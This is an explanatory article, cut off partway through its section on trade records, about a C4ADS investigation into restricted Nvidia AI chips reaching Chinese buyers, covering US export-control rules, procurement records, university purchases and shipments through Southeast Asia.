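# "Covert Compute": the C4ADS investigation into restricted Nvidia chips reaching China

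## US chip export controls and the C4ADS report

*Covert Compute* describes how Nvidia's AI chips reach China despite American export controls. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington that investigates illicit trade through public records, published it on September 9, 2026. Its author, Mishel Kondi, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to describe three routes: purchases by Chinese universities; shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia; and a large importer whose owners are hard to identify. Whether supplying a chip through one of these routes broke US law depends on the chip model, the date, the seller and the buyer.

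### What the chips do and why the United States restricts them

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were first made to draw video-game images. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. This suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because training and using them consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Training a network means adjusting billions of its internal numbers until its outputs improve. No single chip can train a leading model in a reasonable time, so companies link thousands of them in data centers. Buyers and regulators therefore care about both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips.

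The American case for restricting these chips is mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sets it out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the defense sector, makes it hard to tell what a given item is for. Its main chip control therefore applies to every buyer in China, civilian or military.

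### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the chip controls took effect two weeks after the announcement, and BIS had already restricted particular companies' AI chips in the preceding months. Under the controls, anyone sending a chip above certain thresholds to China, or a computer containing one, needed a license.

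An export license permits a particular transaction. The exporter applies to BIS, describing the goods and naming the parties, and officials from BIS and other departments decide. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review, which BIS publishes in advance. For most of the chips in the 2022 rule, BIS set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start by assuming they will refuse. Under "case-by-case" review, they start with no presumption either way.

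BIS measures a chip's speed by its "total processing performance", or TPP. Since 2023, BIS has calculated TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, using whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from July 2026, dates the restriction on the A100 to October 2022. Burgiss (2025), in *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, gives the same month for its faster successor, the H100.

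The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processor speed and one on the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia could therefore keep the processor fast and slow down the connection. It did so with the A800, a version of the A100 for China, and then with the H800, which Gregory Allen described in testimony to a House committee as a degraded H100. These were legal products, so an A800 in a Chinese data center today may well have arrived lawfully, before the rules changed.

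BIS changed the export rules on October 17, 2023. It dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, a chip designed or marketed for data centers needs a regular license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a few banned ones. US officials said it would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported at the time. In a securities filing quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*, Nvidia also listed the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090.

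The RTX 4090 is unusual on that list because it is a gaming card. Under the 2023 rule, chips of this kind do not automatically need a license. An exporter who wants to ship one to China notifies BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead or needs a license. CSET gives the example of an RTX 4090 sold to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, a Chinese internet company, which requires no license. A customs record of RTX 4090s arriving in Vietnam is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing by itself, though sending them on to China without notifying BIS would be.

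The 2023 package also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, including Vietnam, because BIS feared that Chinese buyers would get chips through third countries. BIS presumed approval for most of these countries, so the license requirement mainly let officials see who was buying. Malaysia and Singapore remained outside this system until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for them too, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

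BIS also tied the control to where a company is headquartered, which it had not done before, according to CSET. A restricted data-center chip now needs a license anywhere in the world if any party to the sale, or that party's ultimate parent company, is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, an H100 sold in Germany needs no license if the buyer is a German cloud company, but it does if the buyer is a subsidiary of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. The ownership of a chip importer in Singapore therefore matters legally even if its chips never leave Southeast Asia.

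A Chinese company could still rent restricted chips remotely if the provider had its headquarters outside China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, call this a path of least resistance for firms that cannot import the hardware. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such rentals under export-control law.

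US export policy both loosened and tightened in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set allocations for chip exports from 2025 to 2027. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, according to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. President Donald Trump revoked the framework that spring, as Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions* reported. On April 9 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The H20 was another chip that Nvidia had cut down for China, this time to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). By August, Fortune (2025) was quoting a company executive on the benefits of "every licensed sale".

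The largest loosening came with the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, and BIS put the policy into a rule on January 15, 2026, as a legal summary on JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are heavy:

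- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would serve them.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips on US soil before they leave.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

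Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran doubt it. They expect Beijing to use the H200 as a stopgap while it builds up its own chipmakers, and they point out that American officials have few ways to check what happens to a chip once it is in China. Their view of Beijing has some support. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that China restricted H200 imports and that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. It then stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

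The January rule covers the H200 "as well as less advanced chips", so an exporter who met every condition could now ask for case-by-case review of an H100 or an A100. Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, are too powerful to qualify. They remain barred from China without a license, as Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) noted in November.

| Chip | What it is | Restricted for China from | Status in late 2026 |
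|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data-center GPU | October 2022 | License required; denial presumed unless the sale meets the January 2026 conditions |
| H100 | Successor to the A100 | October 2022 | As for the A100 |
| A800 | A100 with slower connections, made for China | October 2023 | As for the A100 |
| H800 | H100 with slower connections, made for China | October 2023 | As for the A100 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | October 2023 | Exporter must notify BIS, which may require a license |
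| H20 | Much weaker Hopper chip, made for China | April 2025 | License required |
| H200 | Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 | Its launch, under the October 2023 thresholds | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped licensed shipments |
| Blackwell data-center chips | Generation after Hopper | Their launch, under the October 2023 thresholds | License required; denial presumed |

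### Re-exports, chips made in Taiwan and the Entity List

US export law continues to apply to goods after they leave the United States. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which goods change hands within a single country. The 2022 rule requires a license for all three when a restricted chip is going to China or moving within it. A trader in Malaysia who sends H100s to Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China, therefore needs a US license, even if the trader has no office in the United States and bought the chips legally. A reseller in Beijing who passes an A100 to a university also needs one, at least on paper.

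The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, so the rule did not make the Malaysian trader's position any easier. An H200 that reaches China from a warehouse in Southeast Asia has almost certainly been shipped without permission, while one that passed through an American testing laboratory may be legal.

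The reach of US export controls is less obvious for goods made abroad, such as the H200, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brings such chips under its authority with what it calls a foreign direct product rule. The 2022 version for advanced chips sets three conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must exceed the performance thresholds. Third, the person shipping it must know that it is going to China, or into a computer that is. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, so in practice every chip in the table meets the first condition. BIS said it adopted the rule because much of the hardware built on American technology comes from factories abroad,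 and ordinary export rules would miss it.

According to CSET, a firm "knows" of a violation even if it is only aware that one is likely, and the law attributes an individual employee's knowledge to the whole firm. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask questions, and a buyer who means to divert chips has a reason to prepare good answers, such as a plausible end user in a permitted country. BIS can send officers to check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be, but these end-use checks require the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government delays a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, a public warning list. Another 60 days of delay can lead to the company being placed on the Entity List.

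The BIS Entity List names organizations that may not receive controlled US technology without a license, which BIS usually refuses. Officials can add an organization if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds organizations by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote. Several Chinese universities are on the list, including the National University of Defense Technology and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In 2022 BIS extended the control on foreign-made goods for these two and 26 other Chinese organizations.

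Even a Chinese university that is on no list needs a license to receive an A100, so listing matters less for that chip than for the many less advanced goods that other Chinese buyers may import freely. Listing also indicates what US officials believe about the buyer.

### C4ADS and the design of its report

The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) works mostly from documents that anyone could in principle obtain, such as tenders, customs entries and company registrations. It publishes reports, short fact sheets and material for journalists. For a *New York Times* investigation in August 2024, it identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organizations that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. Kondi also wrote *Hardwired Repression*, a May 2026 C4ADS report on data centers and surveillance in the Uyghur region.

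In its July 2026 fact sheet, which previews the university findings, C4ADS calls for stricter checks on resellers, for chipmakers to verify their buyers, and for BIS to work more closely with Southeast Asian governments. This doesn't make the records less real, but readers should know that the group counting the chips also wants tougher enforcement. Checking the count takes some effort, because the fact sheet cites the procurement documents as C4ADS's own data holdings, "available upon request".

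*Covert Compute* presents three separate bodies of evidence. C4ADS describes them together as pathways through which restricted chips "likely reach Chinese end users", but omits "likely" at the top of the report, where it writes that the chips "continue to reach China". C4ADS says its totals "almost certainly understate" the real volume because it counted only chips named in the documents and its search of government records covered about six months.

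The first pathway is direct purchase, a finding that C4ADS does not qualify as "likely." In records from July 2025 to January 2026, it counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions procured. It found them bundled inside much larger contracts, often with suppliers that held no Nvidia credentials. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

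C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The section is headed "Diversion and/or Transshipment", but the text below calls the shipments "diverted" without qualification. Legally, diversion means sending a controlled good to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted, whereas transshipment is only the passage of goods through an intermediate country, which can be lawful.

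The last finding concerns Megaspeed International, which Bloomberg and the *New York Times* have reported to be the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced the company's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control it directly or through other companies. Its conclusion, the most cautious of its findings, was that they "may have ties" to China. The $4.6 billion figure for this finding is much larger than the other two but isn't directly comparable, because it covers everything Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025, wherever the chips ended up.

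## Chinese procurement records and university purchases

The 56 chips in C4ADS's first finding appear in procurement notices that the buyers themselves published. Chinese universities, state institutes and even military units post these notices when they spend public money on equipment, and many include the chip model. Anyone who reads Chinese can search them. A notice's value as evidence depends mostly on when in the purchase process the buyer posted it.

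### Tenders, awards and contracts

A public purchase usually has three stages, each of which can leave a document. The buyer first publishes a tender, which describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. It then chooses a bidder and posts an award notice with the winner's name and the price. Finally, the two sides sign a contract. Researchers tend to call all of these documents procurement records.

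A tender shows only that somebody wanted a chip. An award is better evidence, because by then a supplier has agreed to provide the goods at a stated price. Chinese law also requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, an investigation for the news agency Reuters. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

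The Wire China, a business magazine that compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partner companies with procurement records in July 2026, warns that awards "do not indicate that products were ultimately delivered". The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military's cyber force, could not complete some of its tenders for American AI hardware after the United States tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023. The institute had to post those tenders again in another form, so a count of tenders would include the same purchases twice.

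An award notice dated June 17, 2026 records a purchase by the Shandong Computing Center, also called the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) traces the notice to the China Government Procurement Network, a public website for such announcements. Qiyuan Jiasu (Tianjin) Technology won the contract at a price of 148,500 yuan, or about $22,000. The notice lists the products as "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark" and the quantity as "one batch". The brand column contains only "Yixin", a brand that Qiyuan Jiasu runs, so a search of that column for "Nvidia" would have missed the purchase.

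"RTX5090" might refer to Nvidia's standard RTX 5090, a graphics card that needs a license for China, or to either of two versions made for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D and D v2. The DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, is on general sale in China. Radio Free Asia argues that the Jinan center could not lawfully buy either product because of its listing, but The Wire China explains that companies in China may sell some Nvidia products to universities on the Entity List if the goods come from outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and do not contain too many controlled inputs. A standard RTX 5090 would not meet these conditions. The notice doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the rest of the batch would.

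### Identifying the chip, the supplier and the buyer's military ties

Researchers start by searching for product names. For the 2024 *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and for servers that would contain them. Searching for servers matters because buyers often order complete machines, and their descriptions can hide the chips inside. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, found that military purchasing records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers.

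A tender can identify a chip by its specifications without naming it. The website Live in the Future describes an April 2026 study by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. They read tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Between October and December 2025, Jilin University and several others requested "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. The H200 has that much memory, and according to the website, no Chinese chip could match it. The tenders point to the H200 only if no other card on sale in China has the same amount of memory. The universities may also have obtained something other than what they requested.

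A researcher who knows a supplier's name can look it up in China's company registry, which holds shareholders, managers and contact details. WireScreen (2026) combined award records with ownership and management data for a study of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Small details in the registry can connect companies that appear separate. The Wire China found that Xiamen Yuanchou Intelligent Computing Technology, an Nvidia partner that goes by Rithmax, gave phone numbers in its registration papers that subsidiaries of Inspur also use. Inspur is a large server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Neither company responded to the magazine. A shared phone number is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that either company controls the other.

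The buyer's military ties are the hardest part to judge because researchers use different criteria. The Wire China counted a contract only if the purchaser was on the Entity List, belonged to a sanctioned Chinese defense contractor, or had its name concealed in the official data, which generally suggests a sensitive state organization. It left out universities that do defense work but are not on the list. This test is strict and easy to check, but it relies on the US government's judgment of who is dangerous. Other researchers accept research partnerships or supplier relationships as ties, though some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

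The "Seven Sons of National Defense," seven universities that are all on the Entity List, are the clearest cases. At Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, 26% of the graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to Chinese defense contractors, as did 13% at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Even at these universities, military work may be a modest part of the whole. A graduate of Beihang University, another of the seven, told The Wire China that it "absolutely" had military contracts but that they were a small fraction of its work.

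### The 56 chips

C4ADS analyzed contracts dated from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It valued the 56 restricted chips in them at 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million), an average of 213,256 yuan (about $30,400) per chip.

The average contains a clue to what the 56 chips were. In procurement records from 2026, Baptista found the following prices, here divided by the number of chips:

| Buyer | Purchase | Yuan per chip |
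|---|---|---|
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s for 484,800 yuan | 80,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s for 344,000 yuan | 86,000 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s for 489,000 yuan | 122,250 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s for 769,800 yuan | 256,600 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s for 874,700 yuan | 437,350 |

An average of 213,000 yuan is far too high for a collection of A100s and A800s at these prices. But the fact sheet's examples are four A100s, two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, none more expensive than an A800. If all 16 are among the 56, the six data-center chips would account for roughly 590,000 yuan at the prices in the table. The remaining 40 chips would then have to average more than 227,000 yuan, even if each gaming card cost as much as one of those 40. So either most of the unpublished purchases were of H100s or something comparable,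 or the total includes the servers around the chips. A server can add a good deal to the price. Wuhan University of Technology paid 355,000 yuan for one containing an H100, nearly 100,000 more than Shenzhen University paid per bare chip.

C4ADS reports that restricted GPUs were often "hidden inside large orders covering many products and vendors", which its September report describes as multimillion-dollar contracts. This makes the price of the chips hard to separate from the price of everything else, and the fact sheet includes no method for working out their share. Bundling alone does not suggest concealment, since a hospital that wants an AI system also needs servers, storage and cables, and it makes sense to order them together. But as C4ADS points out, a reader who sees only a contract's title and total price may never notice the four or eight GPUs on page 30.

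C4ADS also found that regional resellers "with no established licenses for selling NVIDIA products" often handled the sales. Other studies found similar sellers, and this is probably the best-supported part of the university finding. Baptista describes several of the winning bidders in the 2026 records as little-known technology suppliers, and Reuters could not find contact details for one of them. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) found that Tsinghua's suppliers ranged from established providers to recently founded companies with little business history.

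A company's standing with Nvidia is a poor guide to whether a sale was legal, because Nvidia's authorization is a commercial arrangement, not an export license. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List for their military ties, with an average contract of about 1.7 million yuan. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. One partner, Shandong Yiran Information Technology, told the magazine that none of its military contracts did, and that its agreements with Nvidia forbid such sales. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network, "but that does not mean they receive products from us". It did not answer questions about how it vets partners.

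### The four published examples

The strongest of the four examples in the fact sheet is a purchase by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT awarded Unigroup Guoxin a contract to supply four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". C4ADS used corporate records to identify the supplier as a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a large technology conglomerate with links to the state, so it is hardly an obscure regional reseller. C4ADS also noted that Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorized Nvidia distributor as of June 24, 2026. That check came at least five months after the contract, so it doesn't establish whether the company was authorized at the time of the sale.

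Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090s for the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS had only a tender document, which it marked "not yet awarded", so its evidence does not show that the university bought the chips. The university is linked to the defense industry because it has been a supplier to the Marine Design and Research Institute of China, which ultimately belongs to the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defense manufacturer.

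The contract at Peking University's health science center was for a medical AI platform at the People's Hospital. Its single lot consisted of an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700 network switch, a Dell ME5084 storage system and a Huawei FusionServer G5500 V7, a server that can hold GPUs. The entry lists no GPU. C4ADS includes the purchase because US export controls also cover the networking hardware, which lets many chips work together at high speed. That makes the switch a reasonable concern, although it isn't a restricted AI chip.

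Minzu University of China, a Beijing university for ethnic minorities, bought a "facial recognition server" for smart classrooms. The entry lists no chip model. C4ADS calls the purchase "particularly concerning" because of the Chinese government's record of using facial recognition against minorities. This concern about surveillance would be the same if the server ran on Chinese chips.

These examples don't show whether C4ADS counted only awarded contracts that specify a GPU or also included tenders. If it counted only those contracts, CAICT's four A100s are the only chips among the 56 that appear in published documents, and the other 52 are in unpublished ones. If it also included tenders, Shanghai Maritime University's order may account for 12 of the 56, and ten of those would be gaming cards. C4ADS writes that the institutions "procured" the chips, which favors the stricter count. The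 56 chips were described as restricted "U.S.-designed AI chips" in July and as restricted Nvidia chips in September, with the same number and dollar value.

The examples give only modest support to C4ADS's statement that most of the buyers have government and defense ties. Government ties are expected at public universities and state institutes. For defense ties, the fact sheet cites "indirect ties" at Peking University, based on a tracker run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and Shanghai Maritime University's work for the shipbuilder's institute. It cites only the ministry for CAICT and no defense tie for Minzu University. Its notes don't place any of the four on the Entity List, so on those notes alone they would fail the test that The Wire China used. The unpublished buyers may be different.

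C4ADS also alleges that the institutions used "their academic status to justify imports" and obscured their links to military and intelligence bodies. None of the four entries describes an import or an attempt to justify one. The fact sheet describes a nationwide pattern, with purchases in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, but all four examples are from Beijing and Shanghai. It includes no replies from the buyers or from Unigroup Guoxin.

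### When and how the chips entered China

A notice that a university in Beijing bought an A100 from a company in Beijing does not show how the chip got there, a limitation shared by every study of this kind. In April 2024, Reuters found restricted Nvidia chips in awarded tenders and traced the sales to 11 little-known Chinese retailers, but it could not determine whether the retailers had used stock from before the rules tightened. The tenders dated from November 20, 2023 to February 28, 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Semiconductors Export Blocked by China*. Nvidia said that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders did not indicate any violation by its partners.

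Nvidia had a good point then, at least about the A800, which had still been legal weeks earlier. The explanation is weaker for the contracts C4ADS cites, which begin in the second half of 2025, when an A100 from old stock had been in China for nearly three years. But used chips can be resold for as long as they work, and the 80,000 yuan or so that universities paid for A100s in 2026 would not be surprising for old or second-hand ones.

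Old stock is also only a partial defense under US law, which requires a license when a restricted chip changes hands within China. Buying Nvidia chips inside China was not illegal under Chinese law, as The Asia Business Daily noted in 2024 and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* repeated about the military purchases. This probably explains why the buyers publish the notices.

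Evidence of this kind is much stronger for the H200. The chip came out after the October 2023 thresholds, so no seller in China can have stock from before the ban. BIS did not open case-by-case licensing until January 15, 2026, the last day of C4ADS's sample, so any H200s among the 56 chips almost certainly entered China without permission. Purchases after that date are weaker evidence because the chips may have been licensed. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress on July 14 that a small number of H200 sales to China had gone through, The Wire China reported, and larger licensed shipments followed.

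On October 21, 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University posted a notice that it had bought two H200s for its management school from a company called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. Baptista notes that the January policy left the restrictions on listed organizations in place. The chips may have been smuggled, or they may have entered legally for an approved customer who resold them. Either way, BIS would normally refuse a license for sales to the university. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters.

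### How other studies compare

WireScreen has the largest collection of records. Costello analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025 and identified a network of 374 companies and organizations, including army units, defense universities, and shell companies. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more than 540 of the records specify a model of accelerator, a chip that speeds up AI. The Wire China reported in June that nearly half of the requests for specific models were for the A100 or A800.

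These figures are weaker evidence of purchases than the press release's title suggests. The sample includes almost four years when the chips could legally be sold to many Chinese buyers, and it includes requests as well as awards. Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The newspaper itself was more careful, reporting that suppliers had agreed to deliver chips but that the records did not document final delivery. Its headline used the verb "sought", which is more accurate for the sample as a whole.

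WireScreen's study is more persuasive on how buyers responded to the controls. Costello said the military took about a year to adapt, by lowering some technical requirements and buying through new kinds of companies that obscured its role. He said the restrictions introduced "a lot of friction". The failed tenders at the Jiangnan Institute fit this account. C4ADS's finding about unfamiliar resellers does too, although its evidence is not fully independent of WireScreen's. C4ADS credits WireScreen in its footnotes for Unigroup Guoxin's ownership, Shanghai Maritime University's defense customer and the Minzu University purchase.

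Military tenders also show more about the intended use than most university notices. The New York Times reported that a Beijing division of the military's cybersecurity unit asked in January 2024 for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research that included modeling infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick have read thousands of AI-related military notices from the past three years. They write that their material cannot show how widely the military uses American chips, and that many of the notices require domestic technology.

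University purchases provide a check on C4ADS's count. In an earlier Reuters story from March, Baptista (2026) found that four Chinese universities had bought servers containing restricted chips from the American company Super Micro's product lines. One was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which announced in July 2025 that it had bought a system with eight A100s. That date falls within C4ADS's period, but Harbin is not among the six cities in the fact sheet. C4ADS may have left the city out of its list, or its search may have missed the purchase. The "domestic" tenders with 141 gigabytes of memory also date from its period, but C4ADS would have excluded them because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. Both cases support its statement that the total is too low.

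The studies overlap, so adding up their results could count some purchases twice. In its Tsinghua study, WireScreen examined 54 procurements and found awards for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. Tsinghua is in Beijing, and some of these purchases may be among C4ADS's 56. The same universities also appear repeatedly in press reports. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces or defense industry were seeking access to H200s. One was Northwestern Polytechnical, which announced its purchase four months later. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes CNN's November finding that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, and that two with known military ties had done so in the previous few months.

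| Study | Records | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS with the *New York Times*, 2024 | Over 100,000 documents searched | After October 2022 | 12 state-affiliated buyers, some on the Entity List |
| Baptista, March 2026 | Public tender documents | 2025 to early 2026 | Four universities bought servers with restricted chips; two more tried, outcome unclear |
| Costello for WireScreen, June 2026 | Over 3,800 military and government records | 2019 to 2025 | More than 540 records with a specific accelerator model, including requests |
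| WireScreen on Tsinghua, June 2026 | 54 procurements | Seven months in 2025 and 2026 | Awards for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s |
| C4ADS, September 2026 | Procurement contracts | July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips |
| Baptista, November 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Several universities bought or rented restricted chips, including two H200s |
| CNN, November 2026, quoted by Political Wire | University purchase reports | "Recent years" | At least six blacklisted universities |

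Of the sources in the table, only C4ADS gives a count of chips. Its 2024 work and the Reuters stories are stronger on buyers because they name universities that the US government had already blacklisted for military work. The 2024 search also led C4ADS to a Vietnamese company that appeared to be sending server hardware to Beijing.

### Rented chips

Universities also rent chips, which a count of purchases leaves out. Baptista found that in January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each to train AI models. Each contract cost roughly what the management school later paid for a single H200. If each covered one server running around the clock, the rate was about 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan at which a supplier offered H800s to the University of Chinese Academy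 of Sciences, according to another notice.

The price makes renting attractive for a short project, but renting also makes the hardware harder to trace. The records contain little about where the rented servers were. The providers were Chinese companies, so under the 2023 headquarters rule they would have needed a license to acquire restricted chips even for a data center abroad, unless they already had them when the rules took effect. The January 2026 rule's safeguards on remote use bind only companies that apply for a license.

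### The replies and the question of scale

Few of the buyers have responded. The universities in Baptista's November records did not answer requests for comment, and neither did Beihang or the Harbin Institute of Technology in March. Super Micro declined to comment on the documents Baptista found. A spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington responded in general terms, telling The Wire China that the United States was unfairly blacklisting Chinese companies on the pretext of national security.

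Nvidia mainly argues that the numbers are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than any of the military's requests, and that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces. His point about scale is hard to dispute. Fifty-six chips are also very few compared with the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

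Most buyers in these records wanted GPUs for smaller jobs than training a leading AI model. The military's cybersecurity unit wanted four servers for password cracking. An institute at Northwestern Polytechnical spent 375,000 yuan in April on computing services that required at least 24 A100s. It planned to use them to simulate structures and fluid flow, according to Baptista.

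## Trade records and shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Trade records document goods at the border, so they can fill part of the gap that purchase notices leave. C4ADS used them to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that carried restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

### What a trade record contains

Exporters and importers file customs declarations when goods cross a border, and carriers keep their own shipping documents. A typical entry contains the date, the exporter, the consignee (the company due to receive the goods), a description, a product code, the quantity and the declared value. Some also include the country of origin and the route. Customs offices collect this information to charge duties and compile statistics. In some countries, commercial data companies also obtain the individual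 entries and sell access to them.

Bloomberg used two of these companies, ImportGenius and NBD, to study Indian exports to Russia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *India Was a Hole*. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an open-source investigations group, found entries for Nvidia GPUs in trade records for the same three countries that C4ADS examined.

Other official figures are only totals. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Taiwanese trade agency statistics reported by Tom's Hardware. The jump might reflect Malaysia's data-center boom, a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion rule took effect, or smuggling. Company names would help to distinguish these explanations, but the totals don't include them. Analysts who want names have to work with countries whose individual trade records are available, which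 may be partly why C4ADS's finding concerns Vietnam, India and Malaysia. A busier route through a country without such records would not appear in the count.

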